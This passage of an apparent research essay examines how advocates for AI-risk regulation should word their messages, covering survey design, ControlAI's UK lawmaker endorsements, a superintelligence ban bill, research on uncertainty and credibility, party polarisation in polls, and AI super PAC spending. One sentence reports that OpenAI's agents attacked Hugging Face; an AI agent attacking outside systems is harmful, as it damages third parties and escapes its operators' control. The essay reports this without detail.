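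The researchers should ask whether participants support the safety tests and how high they rank AI among the country's problems. They should ask whether participants believe OpenAI is really trying to do this, and whether they trust the person telling them. They should also offer a real link for writing to Congress and count how many people use it. A second survey a few weeks later would show how much of the effect lasts.

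The experiment needs a lot of people because the effect of one sentence is probably small. Suppose that about 50% of people support the law after reading the plain text, and the researchers want to detect a difference of three percentage points. They want an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The usual formula gives the number of people needed for each wording:

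n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,360

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two 0.5s are the shares who support and don't support the law, and 0.03 is the difference to detect. Two wordings need about 8,720 people, and a third, perhaps about automated AI research, would bring the total to 13,080.

Social Change Lab planned eight conditions. If it divided its 3,467 British participants equally among them, each group had about 430 people. That is enough to detect a difference of nine or ten percentage points between results near 50%, but not a difference of three. Wilson had only 25 people for each text, so his pilot could easily have missed a difference large enough to decide an election.

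Detecting differences between audiences requires even larger samples. To find out whether naming superintelligence works three points better with Democrats than with Republicans, the researchers would need roughly four times as many people, assuming equal numbers from each party. Effects on rare actions are also hard to detect. If 5% of people write to Congress after reading the plain text and 6% after reading the one about superintelligence, the researchers would need about 8,200 people per wording to detect the difference reliably.

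The basic version of the experiment is still affordable. Wilson paid $125.71 to recruit 80 people online, or about $1.57 each. At that price, recruiting 8,720 people would cost roughly $13,700. Manifund lists $13,175 for recruiting participants in Social Change Lab's British and American experiments. A representative sample and a follow-up survey would cost more, but any of the larger advocacy groups could probably pay for the experiment before its next national campaign.

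## Whether direct language costs credibility

A politician who endorses a warning about extinction puts his own reputation at risk, unlike a participant in a message test. Before ControlAI began collecting endorsements in Britain, it showed its campaign statement to some MPs and parliamentary staff, who all said, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes believed them.

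They were wrong. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed: 93 at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had about three people on this work, started with no contacts in Parliament, and held more than 160 meetings. Among politicians who had not already backed the campaign, about 48.5% signed after a meeting. These figures come from an Effective Altruism Forum post that lgonza co-wrote.

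### What the politicians signed

The statement first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It then says that specialised AI helps science, medicine and growth, but that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

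The word "extinction" therefore appears only in a report of what other people have said. If a journalist challenges an MP about it, the MP can answer that those people did say it, and needs no opinion of her own about the odds. García Martínez uses the same method in meetings. In her earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she explains that if she opens with "AI poses an extinction risk", the listener asks "How so?", and a policy adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly. So she hands politicians the 2023 statement on extinction risk and lets them read the list of signatories, where one politician noticed Bill Gates's name.

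The campaign is good evidence that politicians will sign a statement that quotes an alarming warning, but weaker evidence about what happens when advocates make the claim in their own voice, as MIRI's leaders do. The signatories did make one bold claim themselves, however, by signing a statement that superintelligence "would" compromise security, not just that it could.

The statement mentions superintelligence but omits that companies are trying to build it. The heads of AI companies appear only as people giving a warning, so a voter who knew nothing else might think they were worried bystanders. The campaign has therefore not tested the sentence "OpenAI is trying to build superintelligence." A politician might find that sentence easier to sign than one about extinction, because she could check it on OpenAI's website. Or she might find it harder, because the company it names could complain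 to her.

### Who signed, and who was never counted

A single signature would have refuted the prediction that nobody would sign, but the more cautious prediction, that the word "extinction" reduces the number of signatures, could still be true. ControlAI didn't try a softer statement on a similar group of politicians, so nobody knows whether one would have attracted 60 names or 300. ControlAI would struggle to find out from its own meetings, because dividing 160 politicians at random between two statements would have reliably detected only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more.

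The politicians also selected themselves, since the 48.5% covers only those who accepted an invitation to meet about the dangers of AI. Roughly 46 MPs had signed by May, about 7% of the House of Commons.

A count of signatures wouldn't reveal damage to ControlAI's credibility either. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that they think her subject is stupid. Some who met ControlAI and didn't sign may have been busy, while others may have left with a lower opinion of everyone who worries about AI. She sensibly relies on what politicians do, such as introducing her to a colleague, but a politician who has privately dismissed her does nothing that she can observe.

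By May 2025, about one in three of the politicians García Martínez met had signed, and a year later almost one in two had. The two figures may not count exactly the same people, but the warning about extinction stayed in place throughout, so something else probably caused the increase. She says the first supporters were the hardest to win because they took the greatest risk. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing her to colleagues, and more constituents were writing to their MPs. She also credits deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. A new campaign with equally blunt wording would probably start more slowly than the later figure suggests.

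Some politicians signed without a meeting. If the 48.5% applied to all 160 meetings, it would account for about 78 signatures, leaving 47 obtained in other ways. This rough calculation suggests that many politicians were willing to sign without a briefing to soften the word "extinction".

García Martínez's broader lesson is to ask how many people gave early advice before following it, and to demand much more evidence before changing a message she cares about deeply than before changing a minor one. This served her well here, because a handful of staffers were confident but wrong. But advocates who follow this rule will be slowest to notice errors in the messages that matter most to them, so they should decide beforehand what result would change their minds.

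lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it recruited at or near the fastest rate. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI commented on a draft. The authors disclose all of this, and they publish enough figures for readers to make other comparisons. Counting only MPs gives a less flattering picture:

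| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |

These campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, which only asked MPs to sign a parliamentary motion. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI kept pace with Zero Hour on a subject that most MPs had never considered, which is a respectable result. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of blunt language, because the campaigns differed in almost everything else.

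### From a statement to a bill

The Big Ask ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's supporters have so far produced debates, an amendment and a bill. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). In November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead the Commons' first debate on regulating advanced AI, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

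Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, tabled the amendment in March with ControlAI's help and 11 co-sponsors from three parties. The amendment, known as NC12, would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency, such as a severe threat to national security or human life. It would also have required the minister to report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The House had not considered it by 3 June, according to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a similar power in the Lords. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch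 Up*.

On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain, punish offenders with large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. "No company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control," Sobel told the Commons, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The law firm notes that backbenchers' bills very rarely become law. The government said the same day that a ban wasn't the "right approach", though it left room for narrower measures, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

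Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once led the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). A ban demands much more than binding regulation, so these signatures are better evidence than the first 125 that established politicians will accept strong language. But the lawmakers signed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that news may have persuaded them more than anything ControlAI said.

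The bill and OpenAI define superintelligence differently, which creates a new difficulty for advocates who want to be accurate. The bill defines it as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or evade the authorities. OpenAI uses the word for AI that outperforms the smartest humans. A system could probably meet both definitions, since an AI that outwitted every human could presumably outwit a government. But if an advocate says that "OpenAI is trying to build superintelligence, and this bill would ban it", the company can reply that it has no plans to build anything that evades the authorities. She should explain the link herself: "OpenAI is trying to build AI that outperforms every human. This bill would ban AI that can overpower the government, and I think an AI that clever could do that."

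On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned of systems that could build themselves without human control, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. He proposed four guardrails, including independent checks on developers, but the announcement did not include a ban. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office, but Burnham attributed his concern to talking to the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI labs.

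Burnham told the MPs that the institute believed, but wasn't sure, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He still called for urgent action. The institute's hedged warning reached the top of a government, though a government body with technical staff may be able to express more doubt than a campaign group can without losing credibility.

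### How sure to sound

Some people who fear superintelligence think MIRI wastes credibility by sounding certain. One reader of its communications strategy argued that credibility matters even if respectability is overrated. In this reader's view, a claim of near-certain doom sounds crazy, takes a long argument to defend, and lets opponents mock the speaker as a fool who overestimates his knowledge or a liar who exaggerates for effect. The reader thought a 50% chance of everyone dying was alarming enough, and preferred to say that experts disagree widely, that nobody knows whether superintelligence would be safe, and that nobody should build it until they do.

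A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that "If we build it, we all die" could be true even if making superintelligence safe is fairly easy, because it requires only that companies are on course to build it before they have solved the problem. The employee conceded that the sentence would be false if AI turned out safe without special effort. The employee also argued that MIRI speaks for itself, not the whole field, and that leaders who are sure would be dishonest to say they are unsure. Finally, the employee said that lawmakers constantly hear from people who claim that "the science says" something, so speaking for a consensus may not make an advocate stand out.

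The critic answered that accurately reporting other people's estimates is just as honest as reporting one's own, and admitted to probably exaggerating how certain MIRI sounds. A third participant questioned a different part of the slogan, "we all die." This person thought it was only 25–50% likely to be true even if a hostile superintelligence took over completely, because the AI might spare some people if doing so took few resources.

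MIRI is right that a convinced speaker shouldn't fake doubt. But listeners can't inspect her reasoning in a short meeting, and unusual certainty is one of the few things they can judge. She can honestly add that others disagree: "I think it would very probably kill us. Many experts put the chance much lower, and even they wouldn't let an airline fly at those odds." García Martínez gives similar advice. She thinks politicians, who meet confident people all day, trust visitors who are open about how certain they are of each claim.

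ControlAI doesn't always follow this advice in public. Andrea Miotti, its founder and chief executive, describes superintelligence as something "which no human can control" in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Sobel's claim that nobody knows how to control superintelligence is easier to defend, because a company could rebut it only by showing that it knows how.

### Giving the odds

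Psychologists have tested whether admitting uncertainty damages trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues report five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some with a numerical range, and some with a written statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

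An advocate asked how likely extinction is should therefore prefer "somewhere between 10% and 40%, in my view" to "there's a lot of uncertainty". However, the experiments mostly concerned measured quantities, while her range is her own judgement about an unprecedented event.

More relevant evidence comes from *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), in which Howe, MacInnis and colleagues gave a national sample of Americans a prediction of sea level rise. People trusted scientists more when the prediction included both a best and a worst case, but not when it included only a worst case. The gain in trust disappeared when the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

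Unfortunately, an honest forecast about superintelligence needs a caveat of that kind, because nobody can quantify what such a system would do. The advocate should still give it, but she shouldn't expect candour about the limits of her knowledge to win her extra trust. Many warnings about extinction also give only the worst case, which is easier to fix. She can add that superintelligence might cure diseases if people could control it, so that the listener hears the other end of the range. ControlAI's statement does something similar when it praises specialised AI.

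### Asking for a ban

A computer scientist who testifies about superintelligence has to decide whether to describe only the danger or also ask for a law. Many scientists fear that asking for a policy will make them look biased. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017) by randomly assigning 1,235 Americans to read one of six posts by a fictional climate scientist. The posts ranged from plain information to support for a specific policy.

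His credibility was about equally high in five of the six groups, including the one where he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but lower in the group where he called for more nuclear power plants. None of the six posts significantly changed trust in climate scientists in general. With about 200 people per group, the experiment could have missed small differences, but it is strong evidence against the idea that scientists lose their authority whenever they advocate for something.

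The computer scientist can therefore ask for a law, but which law she asks for may matter. People who worried about the climate may have expected a climate scientist to want limits on carbon dioxide, and may have had their own doubts about nuclear power. A ban on superintelligence follows naturally from testimony that nobody can control it, just as limits on carbon dioxide follow from a warning about carbon dioxide. A halt to all new data centres follows less clearly, so she would need to explain it. The finding also concerns scientists, whom most people already trust. Professional campaigners start with less trust, which is why García Martínez relies on other people's credibility.

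### Quoting a chief executive

People tend to believe a speaker who argues against his own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had students read an argument about how much power courts should have, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, apparently because he had nothing to gain.

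By this reasoning, Sam Altman's warnings about AI should be highly credible to listeners who think the warnings go against his interests. But some of the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups may have thought that talk of danger sells AI. To someone who thinks that, Altman is serving his own interests, like the criminal asking for weaker courts.

García Martínez encounters this suspicion in Parliament. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, she points to people without the same financial interest, but she also mentions what some of them gave up. The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the danger, and some employees of AI companies were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares. Miotti opened his article with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and mentioned the chief executives later. That order seems better, because people who gave something up to warn about AI are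 more clearly speaking against their own interests, like the criminal who asked for stronger courts.

An advocate can cite Altman only for what OpenAI is trying to build, and cite Hinton for the danger: "Altman says OpenAI is trying to build superintelligence. Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, says AI like that could wipe us out."

She also has to decide whether to mention the suspicion of hype before the listener does. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999) reviewed 107 comparisons, covering about 20,000 people, between messages that raised objections and messages that ignored them. Messages that raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than those that ignored it. Outside advertising, raising an objection without answering it was less persuasive than ignoring it. The average differences were small.

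García Martínez's account suggests that she usually waits for the objection. The review favours raising it first, as long as the answer follows immediately: "You may think these companies talk about danger to attract investors. But Hinton was giving up a job at Google when he said it." Advocates should treat the views of MIRI's critics the same way. An advocate who says that many experts put the risk much lower should also explain why she disagrees with them, or why even their figure is too high to accept.

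### Giving a date

Giving a date makes a warning urgent, but the date may pass without the predicted event. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse Now? Communicating Extreme Forecasts*, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found that 48 had passed their dates by the end of 2020. They worried that such failures undermine trust in climate science, though a list of failed predictions can't show how the public reacted to them.

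Tornado warnings provide better evidence about reactions than questionnaires do, because their effect can be measured in deaths. Many American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies by region. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences between the tornadoes, it found that a false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The likely reason is that people who have often sheltered for nothing stop taking shelter, though regions may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

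False alarms don't automatically make people ignore warnings. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

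Advocates have an unusual problem with false alarms. People remember the days when a tornado forecaster was right, but no one would survive to remember a correct prediction of human extinction. The public record of such predictions can therefore contain only failures and forecasts still pending.

Advocates lose less credibility when a feared outcome doesn't happen if they gave it a probability instead of calling it certain. Mondaq reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Suppose one advocate says 10% and another says 90%, and everyone is still alive in 2036. That outcome had a 90% chance if the first advocate was right and a 10% chance if the second was, so it favours the first by nine to one. An advocate who believes the chance is 90% should still say so, but she should know that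 she will lose more credibility than the first if everyone survives.

Coxon said that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but many people will remember the date and forget the "could". MIRI's slogan is stated with certainty but gives no date. It describes what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence, so it can't be proved wrong before then. If a treaty prevents superintelligence and everyone lives, opponents will also find it harder to call a conditional warning a false alarm.

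An advocate can keep the urgency by citing the developer's date for its own goal and leaving the date of any catastrophe open. "OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028" will still have been accurate if OpenAI misses its deadline. An advocate who told a senator "We have until March 2028" would then have to explain why she was wrong.

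## Whether plain talk divides people by party or provokes a political backlash

An advocate can keep her credibility and still lose if voters come to see her cause as belonging to one party. People who urge her to soften her words often fear that voters will divide by party, that politicians will, and that the industry will organise against her. These can happen separately. In 2026 most American voters in both parties wanted people to keep control of AI, but their politicians had begun to take sides, and some of the industry's richest investors were paying to keep regulation light.

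### How far voters divide

Advocates often cite the polls with the smallest gaps between the parties. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Only about 339 respondents were Republicans, so a gap of five points could be due to chance. On a question closer to what Soares would like advocates to say, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

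These percentages are probably too high, because both questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, out of politeness or because they have never thought about the issue. Suppose 70% of voters want companies to have to build an off switch, 20% don't, and 10% will agree with whatever they hear. A poll that asks whether companies should have to build one will find 80% in favor. If the poll instead used the statement that companies shouldn't have to, 30% would agree and 70% would disagree, so support for the requirement would appear to be 70%. The format can also hide a difference between the parties, since there is little room for a gap when nearly everyone agrees. The off-switch question also didn't say what the switch would be, who would control it or what it would cost.

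The AI Policy Institute also asked people to choose between two policies. This avoids the problem with agree/disagree questions, but the two options can be described unevenly. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. The highest figure came from a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation, which only 8% chose. The standards explicitly covered bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the alternative left users responsible for any illegal activity. On that question, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted standards, so the small party gap doesn't depend on the agree/disagree format. The lowest figure was for national-security testing of the most capable models, which 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported.

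A poll sponsor with a cause can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions, the alternatives and the headline. Public Citizen (2026) quotes an earlier AI Policy Institute question in which 75% of both parties preferred "taking a careful, controlled approach" to moving forward on AI as fast as possible. The careful option also included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal that is hard to oppose.

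The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, sponsored its own poll in the autumn of 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) says the pollster reached 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute's summary, reports that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The pollster asked about something close to the developers' stated goal and defined it first, which makes the answers better informed but also dependent on the sponsor's definition. The summary gives no figures by party.

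Pollsters that aren't campaigning also find majorities in favor of caution, though often with a wider party gap. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found in the spring that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Annenberg's second survey found that both shares had risen slightly by the summer. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view in a late September AP-NORC poll. YouGov (2026) had found a much smaller party gap on a similar question in late May.

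| Question | Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI should have an off switch | AI Policy Institute, June | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Mandatory standards, rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, late May | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC (Labow), September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
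| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg's second survey, summer | 80% | 58% | 22 |

The gap in Annenberg's results may be wider because its question asks Republicans to criticise a government run by their own party, which a question about an off switch doesn't do. The AP-NORC question didn't mention the government, but by then Trump had publicly resisted slowing AI down. In the same poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

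Voters are less united on whether to slow AI development if it means losing ground to other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a September Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox presented caution as a way to manage risks, while Politico asked people to consider losing the lead. Advocates who cite only the Fox figure will be unprepared when a senator asks about China.

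### How climate opinion split

In the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats held fairly similar views on global warming. A decade later they were far apart, although the scientific evidence had grown stronger. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared American news coverage with polls over several decades. They found that Democratic politicians appeared in climate coverage more often than Republican ones, and with a more consistent message. They argue that many Republican voters became sceptical partly in reaction to hearing about the problem from Democrats.

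A party cue can work in this way without any argument about the science. Suppose a voter has no opinion on whether companies should let outsiders test their AI models before training them further, and she sees a Democratic senator on the evening news demanding such tests. If she is a Democrat, she learns that people like her support the tests, and if she is a Republican, she learns that her opponents do and becomes a little more suspicious of the idea. This can happen even if the senator speaks mildly and accurately, because she is reacting to his party.

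The climate research is observational, so coverage and opinion may both have responded to something else, such as the cost of particular laws. But it gives advocates reason to worry that agreement between voters can disappear, and that Republican voters can turn against an issue even if Republican leaders don't attack it.

There are signs that this has begun with AI. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). People may have been judging the new government, but that explains less well the answers to Pew's other question, about whether American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. About 60% of both parties had little or no confidence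 in the companies in 2024. Two years later it was 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats. Pew doesn't say why. My guess is that voters had noticed technology executives moving closer to Trump, which would fit the timing.

### Hostile wording or a more important issue

Advocates who prefer mild language think hostile wording could set off the same process. If a campaigner attacks "billionaires" or "oligarchs", Republicans may assume she is a Democrat, whatever her actual politics. The word would then act as a party cue, and she would lose some of the goodwill that the polls show.

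The opposing view is that politicians divide over any issue once enough voters care about it. Neither party gained much by taking a position on AI while it was obscure. Once AI starts to decide elections, each party will look for a position that attracts votes and donors, and the two positions will probably differ. Survey results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center give this view some support. The center asked people whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, at 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. The researchers suggest that AI may be less polarised because it is new and has no established party lines. If that is right, polite wording only postpones the division, and advocates who make voters care about AI will help cause it.

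Data centres offer a partial test, because they became much more prominent during 2026. Annenberg surveyed mostly the same people in spring and summer, and found that opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. The gap between the parties shrank from 18 points to 15, which counts against the claim that attention automatically divides voters. But people can judge a data centre near their home from personal experience, without guidance from politicians. Superintelligence is much harder to judge that way, so voters may rely more on their party.

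Party differences can also narrow. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about AI in daily life since 2021, but Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats are more concerned than excited.

Nobody seems to have tested whether hostile wording about AI developers widens the gap between the parties. Engagious found that conservatives believed an account of a real incident more readily than warnings from executives, but that finding is about types of evidence, and the executives weren't being hostile. A researcher could test the question by adding a party cue to the experiment described earlier. Readers would see either a mild or a harsh version of the same sentence about OpenAI, attributed to a Democrat, a Republican or nobody. Until then, the climate research gives advocates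 more reason to worry about who delivers their message than about a harsh adjective in it.

### Democrats against Big Tech, Trump against slowing down

Politicians divided by party faster than voters did. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how many Democrats campaigned against large technology companies in the November 2026 midterms. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas appealed to unease about data centres and defeated Republicans. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel made his record on state AI laws central to his campaign for the House. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that the AI they are creating risks human extinction. Ossoff was direct about the danger, but he was also a Democrat attacking the rich.

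Democrats won control of Congress, but the election is poor evidence that talking about AI wins votes. They also won in places where Trump had been far ahead, which suggests a national swing with several causes. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that survey respondents who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographic differences. The issue may have moved votes, or people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have picked up the party's view of data centres.

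By the same researchers' count, voters approved 40 of 41 local ballot measures limiting data centres. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Voting for a zoning rule because of noise does not imply support for a ban on superintelligence.

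Republican politicians were less united. Many congressional candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted data centre building, although Trump had defended it by saying people who preferred "squalor" should do without. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, supported state AI regulations. But Trump resisted slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In September, Axios reported him saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

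On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports both the accord and Trump's dismissal of calls for more regulation. The two are compatible, since a voluntary accord gives a president something to show worried voters without a new law.

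Trump seems to have been responding to what people were asking for, and hardly at all to how they said it. His objection about China applies to any proposal to slow down, including one from an advocate who talks only about jobs, so he would still have had a reason to refuse a binding slowdown if every advocate had spoken gently. The word "superintelligence" didn't put him off, because he used it in the name of the accord. Language did matter to some of his officials, notably Sriram Krishnan, who blamed "doomers" after the firebombing of Altman's home.

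Voters have not settled on which party to trust on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a small Republican lead in a September poll by the New York Times and Siena. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Advocates still have some time to keep their cause from becoming identified with one party, but probably less than before the midterms. Democrats will now chair the House committees that question AI companies, Senator Ed Markey has already promised a large number of subpoenas, and Republican voters will see much of this on television.

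### The AI super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished candidates who favoured stricter rules and rewarded those who didn't.

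Public First, a rival network, supports stricter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. So an advocate who talks about "the industry's" opposition to regulation should say which part of the industry she means.

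| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which relies on Public First's own numbers for its total. Supporters of regulation weren't short of money, at least by this comparison. But Andreessen Horowitz's two founders also gave $116 million of their own, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues.

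Win rates are a poor measure of a super PAC's influence, because a super PAC can raise its win rate by giving to candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, which boasted of winning about 92% of its races, won all 74 in which its candidates were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future also gave to many candidates in safe seats, so its 41 victories don't show that voters liked its message or that its money made a difference.

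Leading the Future's bigger bets failed. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the AI super PACs' largest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. By one count, Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Republicans whom Leading the Future had supported in North Carolina and Montana also lost.

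Leading the Future's most important success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI regulation law, lost the Democratic primary for a House seat there. The victory cost the group donations. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, later said he wouldn't give again. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and the observers he interviewed thought this was because the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future instead thought money did more good in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates.

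### Whether the industry was answering words or laws

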